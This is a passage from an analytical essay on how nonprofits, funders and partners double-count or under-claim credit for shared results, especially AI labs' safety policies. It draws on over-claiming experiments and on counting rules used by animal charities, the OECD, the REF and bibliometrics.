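Double counting doesn't inflate the figures of an organization that works alone. X is one example, and its 40 points per $1 million include all the costs of its work. A donor who reads reports from R, C and X will rank X last, although X does more good per dollar than R and C do together. An organization that privately persuades one lab to fix one weakness is in a similar position. Nobody else claims the fix or pays for part of it, and the donor may never hear about it.

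Estimates of cost-effectiveness can also be too low when groups can replace each other. Suppose S is too busy to help in version 2, but a second campaign group, D, could supply the pressure just as well as C could. C and D each cost $1 million, and R's draft is ready. The donor reviews each group on the assumption that the other will be funded, so she finds that each adds nothing. She should fund one of them, because if she rejects both, the lab never adopts the policy and she loses 100 points that she could have had for $1 million.

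Many real groups fall between these extremes, because each could achieve something alone but would add less once the other has acted. Say C alone would bring 60 points, D alone would also bring 60, and both together would bring 80. An evaluator gets a total of 120 by judging each as if the other didn't exist, but only 40 (20 + 20) by judging each as if the other had already acted. Instead of choosing between these totals, the donor can fund one group, which brings 60 points, and then compare the 20 points that the other would add with X's 40.

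An error of this size matters even when estimates are rough. GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and says they shouldn't be taken literally. Since May 2026 it has funded programs that it estimates do at least 6 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. If three groups spent the same amount on a result that needed all of them, and each claimed full credit, a project that did 3 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark would appear to do 9 times as much, well above GiveWell's threshold.

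### When funders count their grantees' wins

Funders also claim credit. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the organization's grants to well-tested health programs have saved more than 100,000 lives. GiveWell (2021), on a page it updated in November 2025, estimates that the money it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000. GiveWell's figure includes gifts it recommended to large donors, and Coefficient gives large amounts through GiveWell, so many of the same lives are probably in both totals. The charities that delivered the nets and medicine can count those lives a third time. Each organization may have good reason to report its figure, but a reader who adds the figures together will get a total that is far too high.

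Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, is careful about claiming credit in some cases. The list includes Coefficient's support for late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine, but a footnote says that Katharine Collins, who helped invent the vaccine as a graduate student and now works at Coefficient, deserves much more credit than the later funding. For housing laws in New York and California, the letter says that grantees "led the charge". These statements claim a contribution, but a reader would need more information to calculate lives saved or homes built per dollar.

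The AI entry is even harder to convert into a figure, because Coefficient takes credit for building a field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the project that became MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient says MATS reports that over 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time on AI safety and security, including a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Suppose S in version 1 is a MATS graduate who wouldn't otherwise have joined the lab, and Coefficient funded R, C and MATS. Each grantee can truthfully report that the lab would have adopted nothing without it. If Coefficient adds up their reports, it counts 300 points instead of 100.

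A funder can avoid double counting by keeping a list of policy changes instead of a list of grantees' successes. It enters each policy once, with every grant that helped produce it, and compares the policy's value with the total cost of those grants. For a program like MATS, whose graduates do many other things, the funder would have to judge how much of the program's cost to assign to the policy.

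The cost of a grant can also exceed the amount granted. Berger writes that many of Coefficient's best grants came about only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organization. He says creating a new grantee initially takes far more work per dollar than expanding an existing one. If a $1 million grant worth 60 points took another $500,000 of staff time to set up, it produced 40 points per $1 million, not 60.

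Smaller donors face a further problem when a large funder is topping up the same organizations. GiveWell gives the example of someone who donates $50 to a vitamin A program that GiveWell was going to fund fully. GiveWell then has $50 more for its next choice, bed nets, so the donation in effect pays for nets. This is why GiveWell publishes the impact of its grants rather than of individual gifts. In AI safety, if Coefficient planned to bring C's budget up to $1 million whatever others gave, a $10,000 gift to C would free $10,000 for whatever Coefficient funds next. The donor could truthfully say she had helped pay for C's campaign, but her gift would have increased funding for something else.

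### How often does this happen?

Todd thought Savoie had exaggerated the problem. Savoie's other example was Fortify Health, a new charity whose founders, early donors and advisers at Charity Science could each claim all of its impact. Todd replied that nobody he knew would count that way. If Charity Science hadn't existed, the founders might have started something similar, or another group might have helped them. If the founders hadn't started Fortify Health, they would probably have done something else useful. He argued that once each organization subtracts what would have happened anyway, the claims rarely add up to more than 100 percent of the impact.

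He applied this to his example of the $6 grants. If GiveWell didn't exist, The Life You Can Save would spend its $6 on something else and still raise some money, so he guessed that the two groups' impacts would seldom add up to much more than $12, compared with the $10 they raised. In another discussion, he said that organizations also undercount some of their work, and that evaluators have bigger uncertainties to worry about than double counting. The other person accepted that undercounting might balance the total, but thought it was more common for a result to need several groups than for any one of them to be enough.

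Todd may well be right about totals for donations and career changes, where people have many ways to hear the same advice. Lab policies seem more likely to need several parties at once, because a draft, some pressure and a willing insider contribute different things. We don't have enough good estimates to say how often they do need several parties.

But comparisons between parties can be wrong even when the total is correct. Suppose three labs each adopt a policy worth 100 points, and three different parties worked on each policy. At one lab, all three parties were necessary, so each has an impact of 100. At each of the other two labs, any two of the three parties would have been enough, so each has an impact of 0. The impacts add up to 300 points, which is the correct total for the three policies. A donor who ranked the nine parties by these figures would put three far ahead of the other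 six, although each lab's policy did the same amount of good.

Giving What We Can has a different reason for counting some gifts in full. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) counts nothing for a pledger who says that GiveWell persuaded them and that the pledge made no difference. But it counts the whole gift if the donor would have given nothing had either organization been missing. Whitfield aims to be useful rather than to find the "correct" attribution. He reasons that because GiveWell already exists, Giving What We Can should be willing to work as hard for such a donor as the whole gift justifies. He acknowledges that some readers would prefer to divide the gift.

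Giving What We Can is right to use that figure for its own decision, for the same reason that C should count 100 points when R already has its money. Someone deciding whether to fund both organizations, or adding up what the two have achieved, would need a different figure.

The same evaluation does divide credit within Giving What We Can's network. Whitfield estimates that an average pledge to give 10 percent of one's income causes about $15,000 in extra donations to highly effective charities. Partner organizations recruit some of the pledgers, and Giving What We Can then spends years helping those pledgers keep their promise. If a partner claimed all $15,000 for recruiting someone, it would leave out the cost of that later support. Whitfield therefore recommends counting $10,000 for the recruitment and $5,000 for the support. He calls the split subjective and says there may be no single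 correct answer, but he thinks the split will give the organizations better incentives than counting the full amount at recruitment.

How much double counting matters depends on the decision. Giving What We Can's *Our impact* estimates that in 2025 the organization caused $16 million in extra donations at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 per dollar spent. If all those gifts had also required another $2.3 million of work by GiveWell, the two together would have raised about $3.50 per dollar, which is still much better than giving the $4.6 million directly to the charities. Other uncertainties can be larger. For 2023 and 2024, Whitfield gives a best guess of $6 per dollar, but only $0.90 if every assumption is pessimistic.

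A donor choosing between two fundraising groups has less room for error. If one reports raising $7 per dollar without counting its partners' costs and the other reports $5 with them counted, the second could easily be the better choice. The $7 is also an average over everything Giving What We Can did that year, so the next dollar may raise less. GiveWell illustrates how averages can mislead with an example in which $1 million of bed nets saves a life for every $5,000, and a further $2 million goes to areas with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million should expect to pay $8,000.

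## Why honest claimants claim too much, and others too little

In version 1, R, C and S can each truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 100 points. But their shares of the work can't add up to more than 100 percent, so if R says it did 60 percent, C says 50 and S says 30, at least one of them must be wrong.

Psychologists have found that when people estimate their own shares of a joint effort, the estimates often add up to more than 100 percent, even when people seem to be answering honestly. The psychologists studied couples, students, academics and museum visitors, not AI organizations. Their results can explain why a sincere nonprofit might overstate its part in a lab's decision, but they don't show that any particular nonprofit has done so.

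### Experiments on shared work

In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much each spouse contributed to household activities such as shopping and making important decisions. The two spouses' claims added up to 103 percent on average, according to *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017), a review of this research. The excess was small, but spouses also overestimated their part in bad things, such as starting arguments and messing up the house. People who only wanted to look good wouldn't have claimed those. Ross and Sicoly also found over-claiming in academic work, and other researchers have found it in athletics and fundraising.

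Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, tested whether people claim less credit after thinking about their partners. They wrote to 484 authors of journal articles with three to six authors each, and 197 replied. Of these, 108 said only what percentage of the work they had done. The other 89 first wrote down their coauthors' initials, thought about what each had contributed, and gave a percentage for everybody. To compare teams of different sizes, the researchers multiplied each person's own percentage by the number of authors, so a claim of 30 percent in a team of four scored 120. The average score was 140 for those who thought only about themselves and 123 for those who considered their coauthors.

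Schroeder mistakenly describes the 140 as the sum of the authors' claims. First and second authors replied more often than the rest and had probably done more of the work, so Caruso and colleagues warn against comparing the score with 100. The average claim for each author position is a better guide. Among people who thought only about themselves, first authors claimed 60 percent, second authors 38 and third authors 30, or 128 percent in all. Among those who considered their coauthors, the three figures add up to 114. Three authors can't have done more than 100 percent of the work, so both groups probably over-claimed, unless the people who replied had done more than others in the same position.

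*Many hands make overlooked work* (Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, 2016) predicted that over-claiming would increase with group size, because people in larger groups have more of other people's work to overlook. Its best evidence comes from a handgrip contest at a Chicago science museum, where 339 visitors were randomly assigned to teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as often as possible for a minute, then estimated their percentage of the team's squeezes. The claims added up to 104 percent in teams of three and 114 percent in teams of six. In the teams of six whose members didn't rate their teammates first, the total was 123 percent. Vanity is an unlikely explanation, because few people's self-esteem depends on squeezing a handgrip.

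Some of the larger figures Schroeder reports are harder to interpret. When 1,962 online participants recalled a group they had belonged to, members of large groups who considered only their own work made claims equivalent to 236 percent. But they chose which group to recall, and may well have remembered projects on which they did a lot. In a new analysis of the journal authors, first authors' scores rose from 205 in teams of three to 261 in teams of six. That could happen without any over-claiming, because a first author who really does 60 percent of the work scores 180 (60 × 3) in a team of three and 360 in a team of six.

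Over-claiming also isn't inevitable. In another experiment by Caruso and colleagues, 136 people wrote essays in groups of four. Two members of each group wrote 15 sentences and the other two wrote 5, all in view of one another. Members who thought only about themselves claimed 25.6 percent on average, close to the 25 percent that would make a group's claims total 100. Those who rated everybody claimed only 21 percent, or 84 percent per group. Here, thinking about others made people's claims lower and less accurate. The researchers point out that everyone's work was easy to see and count, and that the participants didn't think much of their essays.

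Later work supports the general finding. In *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023) found that people systematically claimed too much credit for group tasks that required real effort, but did so less when teammates could discuss their contributions first.

### What each party can see

People are present for all of their own work but only some of everyone else's, so they notice and remember more of their own. They also tend to think of their partners as "the rest of the group", so they overlook what each one did. They usually don't realize that this affects their answers. PsyPost quotes Schroeder as saying that people were surprised by how much they over-claimed: "They think their reporting is accurate."

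A simple calculation shows why larger groups claim more. Suppose n parties do equal amounts of work, and each remembers all of its own work but only half of everyone else's. Then:

Share each party claims = 1 / [1 + 0.5 × (n − 1)]

With three parties, each claims 50 percent, and the total is 150 percent. With six, each claims about 29 percent, and the total is about 171 percent. The total keeps rising as more parties join but never reaches 200 percent.

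Work on a lab's policy is much harder to observe than an essay written in one room. C's staff know about every call and letter in their own campaign, but S argues its case in private meetings. In version 2, C may therefore conclude that the lab would have adopted nothing without the campaign, and claim an impact of 100 points when the true figure is 0. Thinking harder about its partners wouldn't help C, because it doesn't know S was one of them.

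The experiments also suggest that people in supporting roles are easy to overlook. Schroeder reports that groups of three people who all worked directly on a task claimed about 110 percent, while groups of two such people and a manager claimed 120 percent. A lab policy can have many contributors in supporting roles, such as the funder that paid for the draft or the program that trained the lab's staff.

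Organizations that raise money from the public have less reason to look for other causes of a success, because donors are probably more willing to support a group that changed an industry than one of several that may have helped. For example, the page where METR asks for donations also describes the policies that developers have built on its idea. This is normal for a charity and is not evidence that METR's account is inflated.

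Fundraising can favor high estimates even if every group is honest. Suppose ten groups each had an impact of 20 points and tried to estimate it. Five estimate 10 points and five estimate 30. A donor who funds the five groups with the highest estimates will see claims totaling 150 points, when those groups produced 100. Those five will also have more money for next year's work, while the groups that guessed too low may have to shrink.

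Colleagues can discourage over-claiming, since people tend to like over-claimers less and not want to work with them again. Donors are less able to discourage it because, unlike colleagues, they usually didn't see who did the work.

### Who stays quiet

Some people claim less credit than they deserve because speaking up would hurt them, and employees are the clearest case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticizes Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that restricts criticism of the company. Former employees bound by such a contract would take a risk by saying they had talked their employer out of an unsafe release, because that would imply the company had nearly gone ahead with it. Current employees have to keep the trust of the colleagues they persuaded. Karnofsky, by contrast, has written openly about his part in Anthropic's 2026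 revision, but he was defending a change the company had already announced.

Officials differ in how much they gain from credit. Jennings, who holds elected office, said publicly that she had helped change OpenAI's plan. Lawyers on an attorney general's staff have less to gain from publicity. They may also avoid praising outside advocates, since a company could then say that campaigners had steered the review.

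Advisers need companies to keep inviting them back. In his talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, said that METR directly advises many companies on writing their safety policies. The companies also give METR access to their models and free use of them for research. A company might ask for less advice if it expected advisers to announce afterwards which parts of its policy they had suggested.

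Confidentiality can have the same effect. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a closed reception in Paris about the role of outside parties in labs' safety frameworks. It took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. If someone from a lab heard an idea there and put it in a policy, nobody present could publicly name the person who suggested it.

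A lab has reasons to present a policy change as its own idea. Customers and regulators may think better of a company that acted on principle than of one that gave in, and a company that admits to giving in may attract more pressure. Its staff may also sincerely remember their own deliberations best, as the experiments would predict. Anthropic did not mention METR in its 2026 account of the original RSP. Self-interest or memory could explain the omission, as could a wish to keep the account short.

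People can also underestimate their part without any reason to hide it. In three studies, Kruger and Savitsky (2009), *On the genesis of inflated (and deflated) judgments of responsibility*, found that people over-claim when a group's members contribute a lot in total, but under-claim when they contribute little. In both cases they focus on how much they did and pay too little attention to how much the others did. A researcher who spent one afternoon commenting on a lab's draft might dismiss that as trivial, without knowing that hardly anyone else outside the lab had read the draft.

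### Four kinds of published claim

Published claims of influence vary in strength. An organization can say that it did some work, that a lab adopted a policy, that its work contributed to the adoption, or that the lab would not have acted without that work. Only the last is a claim of counterfactual impact.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a donor still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "We did the work" | GovAI "provided feedback on frameworks" | Whether any company changed its framework as a result |
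| "It was adopted" | GovAI notes that many leading developers "have adopted safety frameworks" | Why they adopted them |
| "We contributed" | METR says developers adopted policies "built on this idea" | Whether they would have adopted something similar anyway |
| "We caused it" | Painter credits safety policies with hiring and spending that he doesn't think "otherwise would be happening" | What the companies would have done without such policies |

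GovAI carefully separates the first two kinds of claim. It says that AI companies writing their safety policies increasingly asked for its input, and separately notes that many developers have such policies. It doesn't say that its feedback led to any of them, though a hurried reader may infer that it did.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, recommends improvements and lists each company's progress. For example, it reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and published a more detailed safety framework. The Institute doesn't credit its own index in its summary of this progress. It offers another explanation, noting that five companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

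Coefficient Giving mostly takes credit for decisions its own staff made. In its 2026 post on expanding its AI work, it names the two grantmakers who recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, and expresses pride in cases where staff encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans. It says Redwood's chief scientist "helped conduct" the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which is a claim of contribution. It doesn't claim in the post to have changed any lab's policy.

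Painter makes the strongest causal claim of the four, but it is about what safety policies do inside companies, and he doesn't say that those policies depended on METR. He argues that executives tend to see security and safety teams as separate from the main business. Once a company has promised not to pass a certain level of capability without better safeguards, slow safety work could delay its next model, so executives hire more people to do it. Painter says he has seen this happen, and he is well placed to, though he is also describing the benefits of something his own team works on.

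### How METR's wording has changed

METR has described its part in these policies several times since 2023:

| Source | How it describes the idea's origin | Individuals it credits alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Post from September 2023 | METR had been "consulting with several parties" | Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky, Chris Painter |
| Painter's talk in 2025 | "formulated by METR, with some input from advisors" | Christiano |
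| Report from December 2025 | "initially introduced by METR in 2023" | None |
| Undated About page | "we prototyped an approach" | None |

The earliest account shares the credit most widely. METR, then called ARC Evals, said in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that it was indebted to many people who had worked on similar ideas. It credited the researcher Paul Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design", and thanked Karnofsky and Painter for help with framing and language. Two years later, Painter mentioned Christiano only as one of the advisers who had given input. He also said that many people had since built on the idea, and that a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft had strongly influenced companies' policies.

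By December 2025, METR's one-sentence history named only METR as an originator. The documents don't establish that METR was gradually taking over its advisers' credit, because the 2023 post is a long essay with room for acknowledgments, while the later statements are a spoken introduction and short summaries. "Introduced" is compatible with having had help, and "prototyped" is arguably more modest, since others may finish a prototype. Still, a donor who reads only the recent versions won't learn that Christiano supplied much of the content.

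Karnofsky and METR describe his part differently. METR thanked him for help with framing and language, while he recalls working with METR to develop and pitch the basic idea. Both accounts may be accurate. He would remember explaining the idea to people at labs, and METR's staff would remember the months they spent on its details. The experiments suggest that honest partners' accounts will tend to differ in this way, although a single case can't show that memory is the reason.

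### Asking about the others first

A funder can get better answers by changing the order of its questions. In a study of MBA students described by Schroeder, the shares that members of study groups of eight or more claimed added up to over 140 percent. Students claimed significantly less if they first wrote down their group's size and each member's name. They didn't have to give the others a percentage, so they weren't simply making the numbers add up to 100. A grant application could ask applicants to name who else worked on a policy before asking what they did themselves. It could also encourage them to compare accounts with those partners before submitting.

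Thinking about others' contributions may make people less willing to work together again. In the essay experiment, Caruso and colleagues found that among people who had rated everyone's part, those who had written the most enjoyed the task less than those who had written little, rating it 3.7 versus 5.1 on a seven-point scale. There was no significant difference among people who had thought only about themselves. Similarly, among the journal authors who had considered their coauthors, those who claimed the most work were the least interested in a new project with the same team. If R is asked to list what C did, it may give a fairer account of the policy but also prefer to work with someone else next time.

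## How other fields count a result that several bodies produced

Even a funder with honest accounts from R, C and S needs a rule for counting what they achieved. Animal charities that campaign together, public banks that lend to the same projects and universities that share research have all had to choose one. Their rules differ widely, and most depend on records that people who work on lab policy seldom keep.

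### Pooling the costs of campaigns for hens

Farm-animal charities press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A company that gives in publishes a pledge, usually with a deadline, and many charities may have campaigned for the same pledge. For example, 59 animal protection organizations had campaigned for the worldwide cage-free pledge that the hotel company Marriott International made in 2018.

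In 2019 the researcher Saulius Šimčikas estimated what these campaigns had achieved without deciding which charity had won which pledge. He covered all charities in all countries from 2005 to 2018, and his rule was:

Cost-effectiveness = effect of all the pledges ÷ spending of all the groups

He gave a range for every number. Round figures from the middle of his ranges for eggs are 300 million hens affected (leaving out those that would have been cage-free anyway), 65 percent of the promised change carried out, 15 years of effect, and $60 million spent. That gives:

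300 million × 0.65 × 15 ÷ $60 million = about 49 hen-years per dollar

A hen-year is one year of one hen's life. His full calculation, which also included campaigns for chickens raised for meat, gave 9 to 120 chicken-years per dollar.

Šimčikas pooled the costs because the groups depended on one another. One might film conditions on farms while another negotiated with companies. Compassion in World Farming publishes reports on which companies are keeping their pledges, and these are useful only because other groups win the pledges. He included costs from 2005 onward because counting only 2016, when many companies made pledges, would have left out years of preparation.

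Pooling costs still requires deciding whose costs to include. Šimčikas left out about $25.7 million that campaigners spent on three ballot initiatives in California and Massachusetts, although one of them may have led to an important pledge by McDonald's. Adding the full amount would lower the example from 49 to about 34 hen-years per dollar, but that overcorrects because the initiatives also covered pigs and calves. He also left out volunteers' work. At the Polish group Open Cages, volunteers did the work of an estimated 15 to 61 full-time staff, alongside 22 paid employees.

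Pooling can also hide waste. In version 2 of the three-party example, R and C together yield 33.3 points per $1 million, so the pair looks worse than X, which yields 40. But if S is going to argue for the policy anyway, R's draft is enough without C, and R alone yields 50.

A pooled figure is also an average over past work. Open Philanthropy later judged that the next dollar for farm-animal welfare would do about a fifth as much good as the average dollar in Šimčikas's estimate. In a comment on *Prioritising animal welfare over global health*, Šimčikas reported a newer, unpublished estimate of 65 chicken-years per dollar for 2019 and 2020, and said the figure for 2016 to 2018 was about 2.5 times higher.

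Pooling would work for a lab policy if one funder had paid for most of the groups, because that funder could add up its grants. Pooling would be much harder for OpenAI's October 2025 conditions. The pool would include the advocacy groups' spending and what Delaware spent on outside lawyers and financial advisers. Musk's lawsuit probably cost more than all the advocacy, and an evaluator would have to decide whether to include the legal fees of a competitor who was suing for his own reasons.

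### Giving one charity part of a win

Animal Charity Evaluators recommends charities to donors, and its *Evaluation Criteria* describes how it evaluated them in 2025. It estimated how many animals a program affected, what would have happened without the charity, and how much credit the charity could reasonably take. It applied a discount when other groups contributed, but the document gives no formula for the discount and describes estimates of responsibility as imprecise.

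Animal Charity Evaluators' 2025 review, *The Humane League*, estimates that the charity's work to hold companies to their cage-free pledges helps about 11 hens per dollar. The evaluators had to guess how much sooner the campaign would make companies act, and they gave the estimate only moderate weight when deciding to recommend the charity.

Charity evaluators have little evidence about which charity influenced a company. A member of the evaluator's staff once explained that news reports usually don't show this, and that companies' announcements generally don't mention charities at all. OpenAI's statement was unusually informative by comparison, because it credited civic leaders and two attorneys general.

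The Humane League also leads the Open Wing Alliance, a network of more than 80 groups, and has given its members $12.8 million. In 2024, members won 140 cage-free pledges, which both they and The Humane League could reasonably report. But companies had already carried out 72 of the 140, and according to the Animal Charity Evaluators review, those mostly put existing practice in writing. A lab's new safety policy may also describe what the lab already does, in which case whoever persuaded the lab to write it changed less than the text suggests.

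The Humane League has its own method for dividing wins. Mills and Sweeney (2025), in *It Only Takes 50 Cents*, give the formula:

Hens spared per dollar = hens covered by pledges × share of pledges fulfilled × The Humane League's share of credit ÷ The Humane League's costs

The estimate gives the group 50 percent of the credit for every win, because the group played a bigger part in some wins and a smaller part in others. The result for 2015 to 2024 is about two hens per dollar.

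The formula leaves out other groups' costs, so the result depends heavily on the 50 percent. If a set of pledges spares 4 million hens and The Humane League spent $1 million on them, half the credit gives it two hens per dollar. If other groups spent $3 million on the same pledges, all the groups together spared one hen per dollar, and the others, with the remaining half of the credit, spared 0.67. The Humane League then looks three times as cost-effective as its partners because it gets half the credit for a quarter of the spending. It may have done better work than they did, but the result isn't evidence of that because the formula already assumes it.

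Outsiders can't check the real figures because the group chose not to publish its calculations. In the comments on *Cost effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns*, it said it feared readers would misinterpret them. The post also says hens would have almost no chance of leaving their cages if The Humane League and other activists did nothing. If so, the whole movement deserves credit for the change, but we still don't know what would have happened if only The Humane League had stopped.

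A flat percentage would work badly for lab policies. If R, C and S each claimed 50 percent, thinking it modest, they would together claim 150 points for a policy worth 100. Errors would also be less likely to cancel out than with cage-free pledges, because there are far fewer lab policies. Companies have made more than 2,700 cage-free pledges since 2005, but only twelve AI companies had published frontier safety policies by the end of 2025.

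### Public lenders and the private money they attract

Governments and development banks lend to projects in poorer countries partly to attract private investors. When several public lenders join the same deal, each wants to report that it attracted the private money. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that compiles statistics on development aid, divides credit for the money among them to avoid counting it twice.

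The OECD's *Handbook on measuring and reporting on Mobilised Private Finance* (2025) has a separate rule for each kind of deal. In a syndicated loan, several lenders finance one borrower, and one of them, the arranger, organizes the deal. If the arranger is a public body, it gets credit for half of the private money. All the public lenders, including the arranger, share credit for the other half in proportion to what they lent.

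In the handbook's example, the arranger lends $10 million, a second public lender provides $5 million and a private bank provides $7 million:

Arranger: $3.5 million + (10/15 × $3.5 million) = $5.83 million

Second public lender: 5/15 × $3.5 million = $1.17 million

The two figures add up to $7 million. The rule for investment funds also gives credit for a party's role. The public investors who hold the riskiest shares split half the credit equally, and all public investors split the rest in proportion to how much they invested.

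Development banks use another method in their own reports, crediting the whole $7 million to the institution that leads the deal. According to the OECD, the banks designed their method to show shareholders how much private money they had attracted, while its own method is for international statistics. Anyone who adds the arranger's figure from the banks' report to the second lender's figure from the OECD's statistics will get $8.17 million. The two sides compared their methods in 2019 but couldn't agree on a joint one. They have since resumed talks.

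A key condition in the OECD's handbook is causality, meaning that private investors would not have invested without the public lenders. But for syndicated loans, the OECD assumes this condition is met. If the private bank would have lent its $7 million anyway, the public lenders mobilized nothing and the correct total is zero, however carefully the credit is divided.

The rule also measures contribution largely by money. A small public lender may attract investors by checking a project carefully or insisting on good standards. Participants in OECD workshops recommended that any method take such work into account, according to a comparison of the two methods from TOSSD, an international framework for statistics on support for sustainable development.

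Applied to version 1, the rule would require somebody to decide whether R or C was the arranger:

| | If R is the arranger | If C is the arranger |
|---|---|---|
| R's credit | 83.3 points | 33.3 points |
| C's credit | 16.7 points | 66.7 points |
| S's credit | 0 | 0 |
| R's points per $1 million | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| C's points per $1 million | 16.7 | 66.7 |

The credit adds up to 100 points either way. But whichever group counts as the arranger looks better than X, which yields 40 points per $1 million, even though R and C together yield only 33.3. Loans have documents that show who arranged them, but R and C have none, and each could make a good case that it brought the others together. S gets nothing, as it does when credit follows spending.

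The OECD's rule would be more useful for the narrower purpose of counting the money that AI safety funders attract to a campaign. If one funder persuades two others to contribute, all three may want to report the money they attracted. The amounts are on record, and the funders usually know who recruited whom.

### Universities that share an impact

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) assesses research at British universities, and governments use the results to distribute research funding. Universities submit case studies of how their research has affected the world outside academia. REF 2029 (2026), a set of slides on the next exercise, says that engagement and impact will make up 25 percent of the result for each submitting unit, which is roughly a department.

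Several units, at the same university or different ones, may submit the same impact. REF 2029 (2025) requires each to have produced research that made a "distinct and material contribution" to it. The impact must be one that "would not have occurred or would have been significantly reduced" without that research. If the panel decides a unit's research doesn't meet this standard, it grades the case study unclassified, the lowest grade.

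The previous exercise, REF 2021, also allowed shared impacts, according to Bournemouth University's *REF frequently asked questions* (2019). It set a minimum quality standard for the research behind an impact, which the new rules drop. The REF team planned to publish final guidance in autumn 2026, according to REF 2029's *REF survey information* (2026), so details of the December 2025 version may have changed.

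Suppose two departments submit the same change in government policy as a case study. The first has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff and must submit two case studies, while the second has 30 and must submit three. Each department counts the whole policy change, so if case studies count equally, it determines 12.5 percent of the first department's overall result and about 8.3 percent of the second's.

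The assessors can accept this overlap because they are grading departments, not measuring how much good British research did in total.

A department also can't submit more case studies than the rules require, so it has to leave out weaker ones. A funder could copy this by asking each applicant for its three most important results. A group that had only signed an open letter about a policy change would then have a reason to list other results instead.

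The test doesn't measure the size of a contribution. Once a department has passed it, the panel grades the impact by its reach and significance. Two departments could therefore receive the same grade for the same impact, even if one's research was essential and the other's made a modest but material difference.

The test also handles redundancy poorly, because its wording is close to the but-for test. In version 2 of the lab example, a strict panel would reject both C and S. Two universities that independently made the same discovery could fail for the same reason.

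Several of the REF's procedures would suit claims about lab policy changes. A case study must explain how the research led to the impact, acknowledge other important research, and list outside sources who can support its claims. The REF's definition of impact includes preventing harm, so a campaign that stopped a lab from dropping a safeguard would qualify.

Universities can submit confidential case studies to the REF if the organization concerned gives permission. The REF team doesn't publish these, and universities can keep assessors with a conflict of interest from seeing them. Confidentiality matters even more for labs, since many of the people who know what happened can't speak publicly. A funder could promise a lab employee that only two reviewers would read their account of why the lab changed its policy.

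The REF also counts research for the university where someone did it, even if that person has since left, and the new employer can't claim it. Under a similar rule, Anthropic couldn't claim the work Karnofsky did on safety policies in 2023, before he joined the company, but it could claim his work on the 2026 revision.

### Papers with several authors

People who rank universities by their publications have to decide how to count a paper that researchers at several universities wrote together. Under full counting, each university gets credit for one whole paper. Under fractional counting, the universities split the credit for one paper, usually equally.

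The choice between full and fractional counting can reverse a ranking. Suppose one university takes part in 60 papers, each written with three other universities, and a second university writes 40 papers alone. The first university leads 60 to 40 under full counting but trails 15 to 40 under fractional counting, which credits it with a quarter of each paper.

Full counting can also distort averages. In 2015 the bibliometric researchers Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck argued that it can't compare citations fairly across fields, and they recommended fractional counting for comparing countries and research organizations. In an invented example, a field has three papers. Universities A and B each wrote one alone, with 3 citations apiece, and wrote the third together, with 12. Dividing each paper's citations by the field average of 6 gives the solo papers a score of 0.5 and the joint paper a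 score of 2. Full counting credits the whole joint paper to both universities, so each averages 1.25, although the average for the field is 1.

| | University A | University B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, full counting | (0.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average score, fractional counting | (0.5 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 1.5 = 1 | 1 |

With full counting, both universities are 25 percent above the field's average, although between them they wrote every paper in the field. This is because full counting includes the joint paper twice, and that paper has more citations than the others. Joint papers often have more citations, and the difference is larger in some fields than in others, so a university can gain from full counting just because of the subjects it works in.

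Full counting would have a similar effect on AI safety groups. If the most important lab policies also have the most claimants, nearly every group's record would look better than average.

Fractional counting avoids this, but it has the faults of equal shares. The result also depends on whether the evaluator divides a paper equally among its authors or among their universities. If three authors work at one university and a fourth works at another, the first university gets 75 percent of the paper by the first method and 50 percent by the second. In 2021 Marianne Gauffriau reviewed the literature and found 32 counting methods introduced between 1981 and 2018, so even a field with good records hasn't settled on one.

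Fractional counting would be easy to apply to a lab policy. An evaluator could use it to check whether a group's long list of successes consists mostly of policies that ten other groups also list, but not whether the group was necessary for any of them.

### The same policy under each rule

Applied to the three-party example, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
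| Pooled costs | 100 points for $3 million | 100 points for $3 million |
| OECD rule, with R as arranger | R 83.3, C 16.7, S 0 | R 83.3, C 16.7, S 0 |
| Fractional counting | 33.3 each | 33.3 each |
| Full counting | 100 each | 100 each |
| REF test, read strictly | R, C and S can all claim the policy | Only R can claim it |

The OECD rule and fractional counting both produce figures that sum to the total. Pooling judges the group as a whole, so credit for the policy doesn't have to be divided. The REF and full counting both let claims overlap, but only the REF tests each claim.

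Only the REF test gives different results in the two versions. The other rules use facts that someone could record at the time, such as who took part and what they spent, and these are the same in both versions. That makes the rules fairly easy to apply and hard to dispute, but a donor can't use them to find out whether C's campaign was needed, which is what she most wants to know before renewing C's grant. She can find out from the REF test if the panel correctly judges what would have happened without C.

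### What is missing in a lab case

Animal charities often report what they spend on corporate campaigns, though Šimčikas had to guess many of the figures. The OECD asks each public lender for its own investment, the total from all public lenders, and the total from private investors, so that its staff can find duplicates. A nonprofit that advises several AI labs may not know what it spent on one lab's policy, and the lab has little reason to work out how much its staff time cost.

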